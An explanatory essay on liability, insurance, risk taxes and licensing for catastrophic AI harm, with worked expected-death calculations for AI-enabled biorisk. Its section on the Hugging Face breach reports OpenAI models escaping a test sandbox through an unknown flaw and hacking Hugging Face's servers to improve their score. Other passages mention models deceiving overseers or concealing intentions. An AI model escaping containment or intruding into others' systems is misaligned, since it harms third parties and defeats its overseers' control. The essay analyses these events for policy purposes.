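Some small harms have little to do with catastrophe. A model that gets a drug dose wrong may injure someone, but correcting its factual errors won't stop it from deceiving its overseers. Weil therefore weights each injury by an elasticity, which measures how much preventing that injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions halve the victim's expected harm, the elasticity is 1 when they also halve the catastrophic risk and 0.2 when they cut it by only 10%.

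Suppose the model could cause either of two harms, each with a 10% chance and each costing its victims $10 million. Total expected compensable harm is then $2 million, and the average elasticity is 0.6.

| Harm | Elasticity | Punitive damages if it happens | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model deceives patients | 1 | $8.33 billion | $833 million |
| Model gives wrong doses | 0.2 | $1.67 billion | $167 million |
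| Total | | | $1 billion |

The expected payments still add up to the expected harm, but five-sixths of the total is now for deception. Without the weighting, the developer would pay $5 billion for either harm.

Nobody yet knows how to measure these elasticities, and *N* is nearly as hard to estimate. Weil suggests estimating *N* from tests of the model. If testers thought there was a 2% chance that the model could guide someone through a biological attack, and a 1 in 2,000 chance that such an attack would follow if it could, the combined chance would be 1 in 100,000. Adding up the scenarios that testers think of gives a minimum for *N*, because they will have missed some.

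The jury would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the developer released the model. The near miss is evidence that the model was dangerous, but it also makes a catastrophe from that model less likely, because the developer will probably withdraw it. Neither effect should change *N*, because the near miss had not yet happened when the model was released.

### Objections to Weil's proposal

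In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Cristian Trout (2024) objects that the proposal would need an unprecedented change to the law, that suitable near misses might be hard to find, and that courts' estimates would be erratic. He also argues that the threat of damages would be too indirect to make companies careful, and that they might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in better safeguards. Trout was an independent researcher when he wrote the paper and now works for a company that insures AI.

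Weil has answers to most of these objections. He argues that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed. That is true, but a jury has to name a specific sum, while a regulator can often act on a rough estimate, as the US government did when it banned funding for a whole category of virus research.

Weil also told Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that juries needn't be accurate as long as they aren't biased, because companies respond to the damages they expect on average. This reasoning fails if some awards are larger than a company can pay. Suppose the right award is $10 billion, but out of every 20 juries, 19 would award nothing and one would award $200 billion. The average award is correct, but a company with $131.7 billion, the amount Anthropic held in cash and short-term investments in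 June 2026, would pay only $6.6 billion on average.

A developer might also try to eliminate near misses without making a catastrophe less likely, for example by training a model to avoid small deceptions that people would notice. Weil's formula discourages this if *C_T* means expected harm. Cutting the chance of a near miss from 10% to 5% doubles the damages to $20 billion and leaves the expected payment at $1 billion. But once the chance falls below about 0.76%, the correct damages exceed $131.7 billion, and reducing the chance further saves the company money. At 0.1%, the company would expect to pay at most $132 million for $1 billion of expected harm.

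A more serious problem is that some catastrophes may come without warning. Filan worries that a very capable AI would either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replies that such a system might make a failed attempt first, or might care so much about a narrow goal that it didn't mind being caught. He adds that the threat works as long as a developer expects a near miss, even if none occurs. But he accepts that if near misses are unlikely, governments need other tools. This is a large gap, because the systems best able to hide their intentions may also be the most dangerous.

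### The constitutional limit

American courts normally allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which is harder to prove than carelessness. Weil wants them to drop this requirement. In 1998 the law professors Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which a wrongdoer escapes paying. Courts have not adopted their view, and Weil told Filan not to expect courts to adopt his either.

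The US Constitution also limits the size of these awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the compensation. The ratio is 200 to 1 in Weil's clinical trial and 1,000 to 1 in the $10 billion near miss. Under a nine-to-one limit, a $10 million injury could bring only $90 million in punitive damages, so the developer would expect to pay less than 1% of the expected harm.

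An older case is more favourable to Weil. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the other company much more. The lead opinion includes the example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses, but whom a jury could still order to pay thousands of dollars in punitive damages.

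But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said the relevant potential harm is harm to the person suing. A 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 10 million of the world's 8 billion people gives each person a 1 in 80 million chance of dying. At $10 million per death, the expected harm to each person is about 12 cents. Nearly all the expected harm is to people outside the lawsuit, so Weil's proposal conflicts with this decision as well as with the limit on ratios.

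Weil thinks legislation could solve part of the problem. A state could drop the recklessness requirement by statute, and a clear statute would give developers fair warning, which is one of the Court's concerns. Legislators could instead make developers pay a fine to the state after a near miss. A fine would have to satisfy the separate constitutional ban on excessive fines, but it would avoid giving $20 million to someone who had suffered $100,000 of harm.

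### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models, with reduced safeguards, could hack. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape their isolated test environment. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get a better score.

Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that if an employee had hacked Hugging Face to win an internal contest, OpenAI would have been liable however carefully it had trained him. The law doesn't treat an AI agent as an employee, so Hugging Face would probably have to prove that OpenAI was careless. That could be difficult, because testing a model with fewer safeguards has benefits and may have been reasonable given what OpenAI knew.

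Hugging Face didn't seem inclined to sue when Weil wrote, soon after the breach. But a public interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September, according to Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the group relies on California's computer crime law and on another state law, in force since January, that stops defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

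A court could apply Weil's formula only if the plaintiff had losses, such as the cost of investigating the breach and repairing the servers. The formula multiplies by the plaintiff's compensation, so a group with no losses would receive nothing. If the injured company chose not to sue, the developer would pay nothing for the near miss.

The court would also need to know what catastrophe the breach nearly caused. The models were pursuing a narrow goal that OpenAI had given them. Weil accepts that a developer may not have risked much if it could show it was confident its system had only narrow goals. Investigators could test the same models in a simulation to see whether they would attack a hospital or a power grid to get a better score, and whether they would resist shutdown.

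A court would have to combine the answers with evidence of what OpenAI knew before the breach. The lawsuit claims that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards, as Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If that is true, a reasonable person in OpenAI's position would have estimated a higher risk, and the court might find the company reckless. The court would also need records of tests that ended safely to estimate how likely a breach had been.

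The elasticity depends on which precaution the company should have taken. Fixing the software flaw would have stopped this attack and little else. Better isolation of the test machines would have reduced the danger from any model that tried to escape, so failing to isolate them properly would justify a much higher award.

OpenAI was running the tests partly to find out how dangerous its models were. If a court charged it for all the risk from those models, other developers might test less. The fairest baseline is the same test with better containment, so that OpenAI would pay only for the risk added by its weaker containment.

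### Compulsory insurance

A developer that has to buy insurance pays for some of its risk before anything goes wrong. Weil suggests that a regulator estimate the worst harm a model could do and require the developer to insure against it. A developer that couldn't find affordable coverage couldn't release the model. This would help with companies whose leaders don't believe in the danger, since they would have to convince an insurer, which loses money if it underestimates the risk.

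Companies that underestimate the risk may be common at the frontier. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) writes that the most successful developers are likely to be those that underestimate it most. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

But insurance leaves out most of the expected harm from very large catastrophes. Weil told Filan that policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, which is enough to compensate for 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. If a release has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 10 million people, the insurer's expected payout is

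$$\frac{\$10\text{ billion}}{100{,}000} = \$100{,}000$$

while the expected harm is $1 billion. Even if the insurer charged a hundred times its expected payout to allow for uncertainty, the premium would be only 1% of the expected harm.

Insurers generally cover losses only if they are accidental, bounded and possible to assess, and if both sides will accept the premium. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) takes these criteria from the insurance scholar Berliner (1982). Extinction is not a bounded loss, and smaller AI disasters can also be hard to insure because many customers may make claims at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a flaw in one model could affect thousands of policyholders.

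The report's contributors think insurers could offer explicit AI cover worth billions of dollars by 2030, but only if insurers share data and agree on standards. Several contributors work for insurers and would profit from a larger market. Even so, the contributors accept that ordinary policies won't cover the largest disasters, and they suggest a mutual insurer for developers, catastrophe bonds and government support.

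A mutual is an insurer owned by its customers. If developers A, B and C formed one, each would help pay for the others' accidents, so each would have a reason to check the others' safeguards. But they might also agree to overlook one another's weak safeguards, or refuse to show their rivals how their models work. An outside inspector who reported only to the mutual would address the secrecy, but wouldn't stop the developers from colluding.

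Catastrophe bonds raise money for compensation before a disaster. Suppose a mutual insurer borrows $1 billion from investors and pays them $20 million a year on top of ordinary interest. If a disaster listed in the contract happens, the insurer keeps the $1 billion and uses it to pay victims. Investors who accept these terms presumably think the chance of losing their money is no more than about 2% a year. But the price can't be used to estimate the chance of extinction, because investors would be dead and have no use for the money.

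### When insurance reduces the risk

Insurance can make a company less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, an effect economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces risk only if the insurer's influence outweighs that effect.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, and a precaution costing $30 million a year would cut the chance to 0.2%. The table shows how much the precaution saves the developer in expected damages or premiums.

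| Situation | Annual saving from the precaution | Does the developer pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, enough assets to pay | $80 million | Yes |
| No insurance, assets of only $1 billion | $8 million | No |
| Full insurance, same premium either way | Nothing | No |
| Full insurance, premium falls with the risk | $80 million | Yes |

If an insurer charges every developer the same premium, it covers the average risk without reducing it, and it removes a rich developer's reason to be careful. If it instead inspects each developer and adjusts the premium, it gives developers that couldn't pay for their own accidents a much stronger reason to be careful. This includes frontier developers, since none of them could pay for a large enough disaster.

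According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, some insurers enforce safety codes, pay for research and even lobby for stricter regulation. Others win customers by charging too little, or encourage policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. The paper recommends that mandatory insurance for developers cover only catastrophic risks and come from a single specialised insurer that would not have to compete on price. It also recommends barring developers from insuring themselves through companies they wholly own, since nobody outside would then check their safeguards.

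Trout's best evidence comes from nuclear power. Accidents are too rare for insurers to rely on past claims, so they send engineers to inspect the plants. The industry's mutual insurer also requires its members to join a body that inspects plants and shares good practice. When a utility's two top executives ignored that body's warnings, it passed them on to the board and the federal regulator, which led to the executives' removal. But nuclear operators also face strict government regulation and public fear of accidents, so insurance can't fully explain their safety.

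### The nuclear liability bargain

America's Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much the nuclear industry must pay for an accident and requires operators to carry insurance. The operator's own insurance pays claims first, followed by an industry-wide pool. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues put the first at about $500 million and the second at about $13 billion, with the government backing both. All the country's reactor operators contribute to the pool after a serious accident, so each has a financial interest in the others' safety.

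Trout wants a similar system for frontier AI. Developers would be strictly liable for disasters and for events that "easily could have caused catastrophic losses". They would also be exclusively liable, so victims could not sue the businesses that used the model. This would simplify lawsuits and make it clear to insurers who needed cover. But if a bank switched off a model's monitoring and a disaster followed, the developer would have to pay for the damage instead of the bank.

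He would also cap what a developer could owe. He thinks raising the cap far above $200 billion would make companies do less AI work without making them more careful. Weil objects that a cap makes the public bear the largest losses. He thinks a cap can make sense for nuclear power, because regulators know how to make reactors safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe.

Trout makes a good point that bankruptcy already caps liability. A developer with $131.7 billion can't pay $200 billion, so victims would recover more under a $200 billion cap if the developer had to carry insurance for the full amount. Insurers would have to offer about twenty times as much cover as they do now.

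Weil is still right that a cap leaves most of the risk uncharged. If a disaster kills 10 million people, a $200 billion cap covers 0.2% of the harm. Removing the cap wouldn't help much, since the developer couldn't pay the rest. Legislators could keep the cap on what victims can claim and charge the developer separately, in advance, for the risk above it.

### A state insurer or a tax on risk

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the government insure large developers against disasters too big for private insurers. Each developer would pay a fee for expected harm before every large training run. Officials would estimate how bad each disaster would be, and experts, including developers, would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey.

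Developers would want to give low estimates to reduce their fees, so Trout would leave out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee and fine developers that coordinated their answers. He would also score answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer. Experts earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if experts expected 10% of the group to put the chance of a disaster above 1 in 1,000 and 20% did, those 20% would get a bonus.

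In theory, honest answers earn the most if everyone expects most of the others to be honest. But a panel of experts can all answer honestly and still be wrong. The survey would therefore make the estimates harder for developers to manipulate, though it wouldn't resolve the uncertainty about AI risk.

Nuclear operators paid fees for government cover, which Trout criticises because the fees depended only on a plant's maximum power. An operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running it more safely. His own scheme could have the same defect. He recommends basing the fee on the computing power used for training, adjusted for how efficiently the developer used it. A careful developer and a reckless one with the same adjusted figure would therefore pay the same, unless the survey also covered their safeguards.

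The fees would help pay for safety research. The government would add to developers' contributions to a project, and would add more when many developers supported it. Under the usual version of this rule, the project receives the square of the sum of the contributions' square roots. If three developers gave $1 million each, it would receive $9 million, $6 million of it from the government. If one developer gave the whole $3 million, the government would add nothing. This rewards research that many companies find useful but that each might otherwise leave its rivals to fund.

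*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation can make the public pay for losses while companies keep the profits. Fees that reflected each developer's risk would largely answer this objection, but fees set too low would be a hidden subsidy. The government also could not compensate anyone after extinction. Trout acknowledges this and says his scheme can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, a tax equal to the harm an activity does to other people.

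In the earlier example, the tax on releasing the model would be $1 billion. Unlike punitive damages, a tax doesn't require a near miss, a willing plaintiff or a change to the rules on recklessness. But officials would have to estimate the risk before seeing how the model failed.

Weil supports taxing carbon by the tonne but opposes taxing AI by size, which is a poor measure of danger. He would rather charge for failures and subsidise AI's public benefits separately. Both charges require an estimate of *N*, so the choice between them depends on whether the extra information from waiting for a near miss justifies the risk that none occurs.

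A government could use both a tax and liability for damages, but it would have to avoid charging twice for the same harm. If the developer paid a $1 billion tax and also faced a 10% chance of $10 billion in damages, its expected payment would be $2 billion for $1 billion of expected harm. Subtracting ten times the tax from the damages would bring the expected payment back to $1 billion. Subtracting only the $1 billion it had paid would leave an expected payment of $1.9 billion.

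### How rocket launches are licensed

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already uses expected harm to decide which commercial rocket launches to license in the United States. Under rules it adopted in 2020, a launch may create no more than 0.0001 expected casualties among the public, counting deaths and serious injuries. If a rocket has a 1% chance of failing over land, and such a failure would kill or seriously injure 0.005 people on average, the launch creates 0.00005 expected casualties, which is within the limit. The rules also limit each member of the public's chance of becoming a casualty to 1 in a million.

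The FAA also calculates the maximum probable loss, which for third parties is the largest loss with at least a 1 in 10 million chance. The company must insure against claims up to that amount, though never for more than $500 million. Congress has provided for the government to pay some claims above the insured amount.

The AI release in the earlier example would meet one of these safety limits and fail the other. Each person's risk of death is 1 in 80 million, well below the limit of 1 in a million, but the 100 expected deaths are a million times the limit for a launch. To meet that limit, the chance of killing 10 million people would have to be 1 in 100 billion or less, and no developer's analysis is reliable enough to support such a claim. The maximum probable loss would be at least $100 trillion, so insurance capped at $500 million would cover almost none of it.

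A regulator copying the FAA's method would therefore need different limits and much better estimates. Launch analysts can calculate where debris will fall and how many people live there. For a new rocket with little or no flight record, they use the record of earlier new rockets. Analysts of AI risk have no such record, so a regulator would have to start from an independent panel's estimates.

A regulator would also have to decide what it was licensing. A rocket launch is over quickly, but a developer may change a model's tools and permissions for years after releasing it. Each major change would need a new estimate of expected harm. For many launches, the company must be able to stop a rocket that strays off course. A developer could meet a similar requirement for a model on its own computers, but not for one that anyone can download.

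### How much society should spend

The expected harm from AI also helps determine how much is worth spending to prevent it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its economic output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000.

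How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's model, the best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times V$$

Here *δ* is the risk of extinction, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. *η* is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a risk of 1%, a life worth 180 years of consumption and an effectiveness of 0.01, the right side is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of its income.

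In the full model, the effectiveness of spending can change as spending rises. Jones's baseline assumes a one-time 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of that removable part. He counts only the lives of people alive today, except in the last row.

| Assumption changed | Best annual spending, share of output | Risk that remains |
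|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

These figures depend on guesses about how effective the spending would be. No one knows what a year of America's economic output would achieve in AI safety research, and there aren't enough trained researchers to absorb even a small part of it soon. The model makes more sense if spending includes lost output, as in the pandemic. Delaying a dangerous AI system would then count as spending, and it wouldn't require thousands of new experts.

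Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs, mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. A government can't use the average to decide what to spend, because each run calculates the optimum for a known risk and a known effect of spending, and a government has to choose without knowing either.

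Spending at least 1% of output was best in 65.1% of the runs. For the United States, 1% would be about $290 billion a year, more than eight times Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research, but he leaves the question open. Developers could pay part of such a budget, but they are currently too small to pay all of it, so taxpayers would have to provide much of the rest.

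## A worked attribution and how to check one

Suppose a developer, D, sells an AI model that can coach people through laboratory work on viruses, and several rivals sell similar models. An analyst wants to know how many of one year's expected deaths from human-caused epidemics to attribute to D. D and its rivals are fictional, but the probabilities come from a real survey.

### The inputs

The probabilities are the ones already used to estimate the risk from biological misuse. The 46 experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* estimated the probability of epidemics in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people.

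| Input | Value | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic in the year | 0.3% | Forecast |
| Chance if AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | Forecast |
| Chance if there are also safeguards | 0.4% | Forecast, applied by assumption |
| Deaths per epidemic, low case | 100,000 | Assumption |
| Deaths per epidemic, high case | 10 million in one epidemic out of ten, 100,000 in the others | Assumption |
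| D's market share | 40% | Assumption |
| D's leave-one-out contribution | 5% of the added risk | Assumption |
| Which share rule to apply | Depends on the purpose | Value judgement |
| Whose deaths count | Everyone's, equally | Value judgement |
| Whether to subtract benefits | No | Value judgement |
| Whether to deduct the attackers' share | No | Value judgement |

The 0.3% is the experts' overall forecast, so it already includes a little of the risk from AI. But most of the experts expected models to gain these abilities between 2030 and 2040, so the figure is a fair substitute for the risk without them.

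The 0.4% comes from a different scenario, in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The experts' median forecast rose to 1.25% in that scenario, but fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaking and the law made suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. Using 0.4% alongside 1.5% assumes that these precautions would bring both dangers down to the same level.

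The 1.5% applies only if AI can match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, years before most of the experts expected, but later evidence counts against treating 1.5% as the present risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters after o3 had passed the test, and the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%. In a separate trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with access to AI, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The median forecast fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned these results.

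The trial tested models from summer 2025, so it can't show what the latest ones would do. But it shows that a model can score well on tests without giving useful help in a laboratory. The 1.5% is best understood as the risk if models give people the skill the experts had in mind, and D's figure depends on the same condition.

The number of deaths per epidemic is the weakest input. The survey's threshold of 100,000 deaths is a minimum, and the high case is invented. The high case isn't extreme, though. It averages 1.09 million deaths, while Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that an epidemic started by a lone attacker would kill 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

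Other analysts attribute almost all the harm to the largest pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assigns no deaths to pandemics that kill less than 1% of the population. Both kinds of epidemic in D's example would count as zero deaths under that convention, because each kills fewer than 80 million people, which is 1% of humanity. Yet the paper's milder scenario starts from an annual risk of 0.002% per person, or about 160,000 expected deaths a year worldwide, while D's high case gives only 3,270 at the 0.3% forecast.

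### The calculation

If AI raises the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, it adds 1.2 percentage points. In the low case, the added harm is

$$1.2\% \times 100{,}000 = 1{,}200 \text{ expected deaths}$$

and in the high case it is

$$1.2\% \times (0.1 \times 10{,}000{,}000 + 0.9 \times 100{,}000) = 13{,}080$$

With safeguards, AI adds only 0.1 points, which gives 100 deaths in the low case and 1,090 in the high case. These totals are for the whole industry, and D's part depends on the share rule.

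| | No safeguards | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, low case | 1,200 | 100 |
| Industry, high case | 13,080 | 1,090 |
| D at 40% market share, low case | 480 | 40 |
| D at 40% market share, high case | 5,232 | 436 |
| D at 5% leave-one-out, low case | 60 | 5 |
| D at 5% leave-one-out, high case | 654 | 55 |

The 5% means that if D alone withdrew its model, the annual chance of an epidemic would fall by only 0.06 percentage points, because most attackers would turn to a rival. The 40% is D's share of customers. Both can be true of the same company, so a critic could quote 5,232 deaths without safeguards and D could quote 60. The share rule accounts for a factor of 8 in this gap, and the death toll accounts for the remaining factor of 11.

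### Which choice matters most

The next table starts from the critic's 5,232 and changes one input at a time.

| Change | D's expected deaths | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A forecaster at the lower quartile | 87 | 60 times lower |
| Safeguards hold the risk at 0.4% | 436 | 12 times lower |
| Every epidemic kills 100,000 | 480 | 11 times lower |
| 5% leave-one-out contribution | 654 | 8 times lower |
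| AI raises the risk to 0.7%, not 1.5% | 1,744 | 3 times lower |
| Include the existing 0.3% risk | 6,540 | 1.25 times higher |
| A forecaster at the upper quartile | 17,440 | 3.3 times higher |
| The largest epidemics kill 100 million | 48,432 | 9 times higher |

The choice of forecaster makes the biggest difference. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more. If AI multiplies each forecast by five, as it multiplied the experts' median, D's figure is 200 times higher at the upper quartile than at the lower. The 0.7% is the median forecast from the same survey when people imagined a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

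Of the choices D or its critics make, safeguards matter most. D can block jailbreaks and refuse to let people download its model, but DNA screening is up to governments.

Suppose D's safeguards made its model useless to attackers while its rivals changed nothing. This would reduce the risk as much as withdrawing the model, so D's leave-one-out figure in the high case would fall from 654 to zero. Under the market share rule, D's figure at a 40% share would fall only from 5,232 to 4,970, because the industry's total would shrink by just 5%. D could lower that figure far more by losing half its customers to a more reckless company. The market share rule is therefore a poor incentive unless a regulator adjusts it for how dangerous each model is.

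D could also try to lower its figure with evidence, by paying an independent group to repeat the laboratory trial with its current model, with and without safeguards. If novices did no better with the model, D would have a good argument for using a smaller rise than 1.2 points. But the trial might show that the model helped a great deal, so D should agree beforehand to publish the result either way.

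### How to publish the result

A number such as 5,232 is useless without the choices behind it. If D's board wanted to know how much harm it would risk by releasing the model without safeguards, the published result should look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028, if AI gives people the practical skill of top virologists |
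| Baseline | The same year and the same rivals, without D's model |
| Result | About 60 to 650 expected deaths |
| Range across forecasters | About 1 to 2,000 expected deaths, from the lower to the upper quartile |
| Share rule | Leave-one-out, at an assumed 5% of the added risk |
| Gross or net | Gross |
| Intended use | Deciding whether D should release the model without safeguards |

The figures 60 and 650 come from the two assumptions about deaths per epidemic, so they are not the ends of a confidence interval. The wider range also allows for disagreement about the probability, but not for doubt about the 5%.

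An official dividing the cost of a compensation fund among developers would need a different share rule. If the official used market share, D's figure would be about 500 to 5,000. Combining the two results into one range of 60 to 5,000 would be a mistake, because most of the width would come from answering two different questions.

### Errors in shares, baselines and benefits

The quickest way to check someone else's figure is to apply the same reasoning to every developer and add up the results. If a critic holds D responsible for all 13,080 deaths because its model could have helped the attacker, then by the same reasoning each rival is also responsible for 13,080. With five developers, the shares add up to 65,400 deaths, five times the original total. Leave-one-out contributions can correctly add up to more than the total, but then nobody should present them as shares of it.

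**A baseline that changes midway** occurs when one step of a calculation ends at one number and the next step begins at another. In the experts' forecasts, safeguards cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, a fall of 0.85 percentage points. If an analyst subtracted those 0.85 points from 1.5%, the result would be 0.65%, and the industry's added harm in the low case would be 350 deaths instead of 100. Cutting 1.5% by the same proportion would give 180 deaths. The survey didn't include a question that would settle which is right, so the analyst has to say which assumption they made.

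D would make the same mistake in its own favour if it cited its rivals to reduce the risk attributed to it but took full credit for every medical discovery made with its model.

A reader can detect undisclosed subtraction of benefits by multiplying the published inputs and comparing the answer with the published result. If D's inputs give 60 deaths but D reports 20, the missing 40 may be people it expects to save through faster vaccine research. D may have good evidence for that, but it should report both 60 gross and 20 net. A negative result reveals the subtraction without this check, because a gross count of expected deaths can't be below zero.

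### Errors in the probabilities

When someone uses a conditional probability as an unconditional one, an "if" disappears between the source and the claim. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI will have the virologists' skill in 2028. Treating 0.3% as the risk without it, the overall chance of an epidemic is

$$0.6 \times 1.5\% + 0.4 \times 0.3\% = 1.02\%$$

The added harm in the low case is then 720 expected deaths, not 1,200. A reader should look for the condition in the original survey question, because headlines and summaries often omit it.

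Annual and cumulative risks are also easy to confuse. A constant annual risk of 1.5% gives a 14% chance of at least one epidemic over ten years, while 0.3% a year gives 3%. Someone who compared 14% with 0.3% would conclude that AI made epidemics 47 times more likely, when the real increase is fivefold. The usual warning sign is a percentage given without a time period. Death estimates can be confused in the same way, since 1,200 expected deaths a year and 12,000 over a decade describe the same risk.

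Multiplying a median by an average is harder to detect, and readers can make this mistake even when the source is careful. Righetti estimates what would happen if AI helped many more science graduates synthesise viruses and plan attacks. He puts the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker at 0.15% now and about 1% with such AI. He reports 2,000 expected deaths a year now and 14,000 with AI. But multiplying 0.15% by his 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives 3,750 deaths a year, not the 2,000 he reports.

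The gap arises because Righetti's central figures are medians from a simulation with many uncertain inputs, and the median of a product needn't equal the product of the medians. Calling the result "expected deaths" is a larger problem, because that term refers to the average, which a few simulated disasters with enormous death tolls can pull far above the median. His 90% range for the AI case runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. If the results are roughly lognormal (bell-shaped when plotted in powers of ten), the average is about four times the median, or nearly 60,000 deaths a year. Readers can at least find this problem, because Righetti publishes his inputs and ranges.

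His figure also covers only lone attackers and very small groups, and it isn't broken down by developer. Anyone who wanted to attribute part of it to a company would still have to choose a rule for calculating that company's share.

The calculation for D has a related weakness, because it multiplies the experts' median forecasts by an average death toll, and the average of their forecasts would probably be higher. In the later survey, a quarter of forecasters gave at least 1% and another quarter gave between 0.3% and 1%, so the average must be above the median of 0.3%, perhaps far above it. Each forecaster's probability can't be multiplied by their own expected death toll before averaging, because the survey summaries don't include those death tolls.

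False precision is the easiest error to see. D's figure of 5,232 has four digits, but the market share and the one-in-ten chance of a large epidemic are round guesses. If one epidemic in nine were large, the figure would be 5,760. Only the first digit is meaningful, so D's critics should say "about 5,000". The exact number is useful in the calculation, where it lets readers reproduce the arithmetic.

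### A headline about Anthropic

Published claims about how many expected deaths are attributable to one company usually lack most of the entries in D's table. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about AI, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, publicly agreed with him. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport responded to Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years.

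Newport's headline could lead readers to calculate expected deaths, though he doesn't do so himself. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Hubinger said "more than" 10%, so on his view that figure is a minimum.

The headline fails the check on shares. Hubinger was estimating the risk from AI as a whole, so by the same reasoning OpenAI and Google would each be responsible for another 800 million deaths. He didn't estimate Anthropic's share. If it were 5%, the contribution we invented for D, Anthropic's figure would be 40 million deaths, so the accusation would still be serious after the correction.

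The estimate was also Hubinger's personal opinion, not Anthropic's official figure. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he later said the risk from current models remained low. The 800 million is therefore the expected harm from systems that companies haven't yet built, not from the models Anthropic sells today.

Other coverage changed the period. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "this decade", while the article correctly gives it as "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger accurately but then describes his estimate as the chance that AI destroys humanity "by 2030". If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 4% chance by the end of 2030, or roughly 350 million expected deaths.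 Shendruk's main complaint is that the 10% sounds more scientific than it is, and that is still fair.

Newport doubts that AI agents built on language models can become superintelligent and threaten humanity's existence, so his headline relies on a probability he doesn't accept. His better argument is that the companies are recklessly pursuing something their own staff consider deadly. He wants them to stop giving hacking tools to agents that run for days without supervision, which he thinks would cost them almost no revenue. If he is right about the cost, the case for stopping holds whether the expected toll is 800 million or 800.
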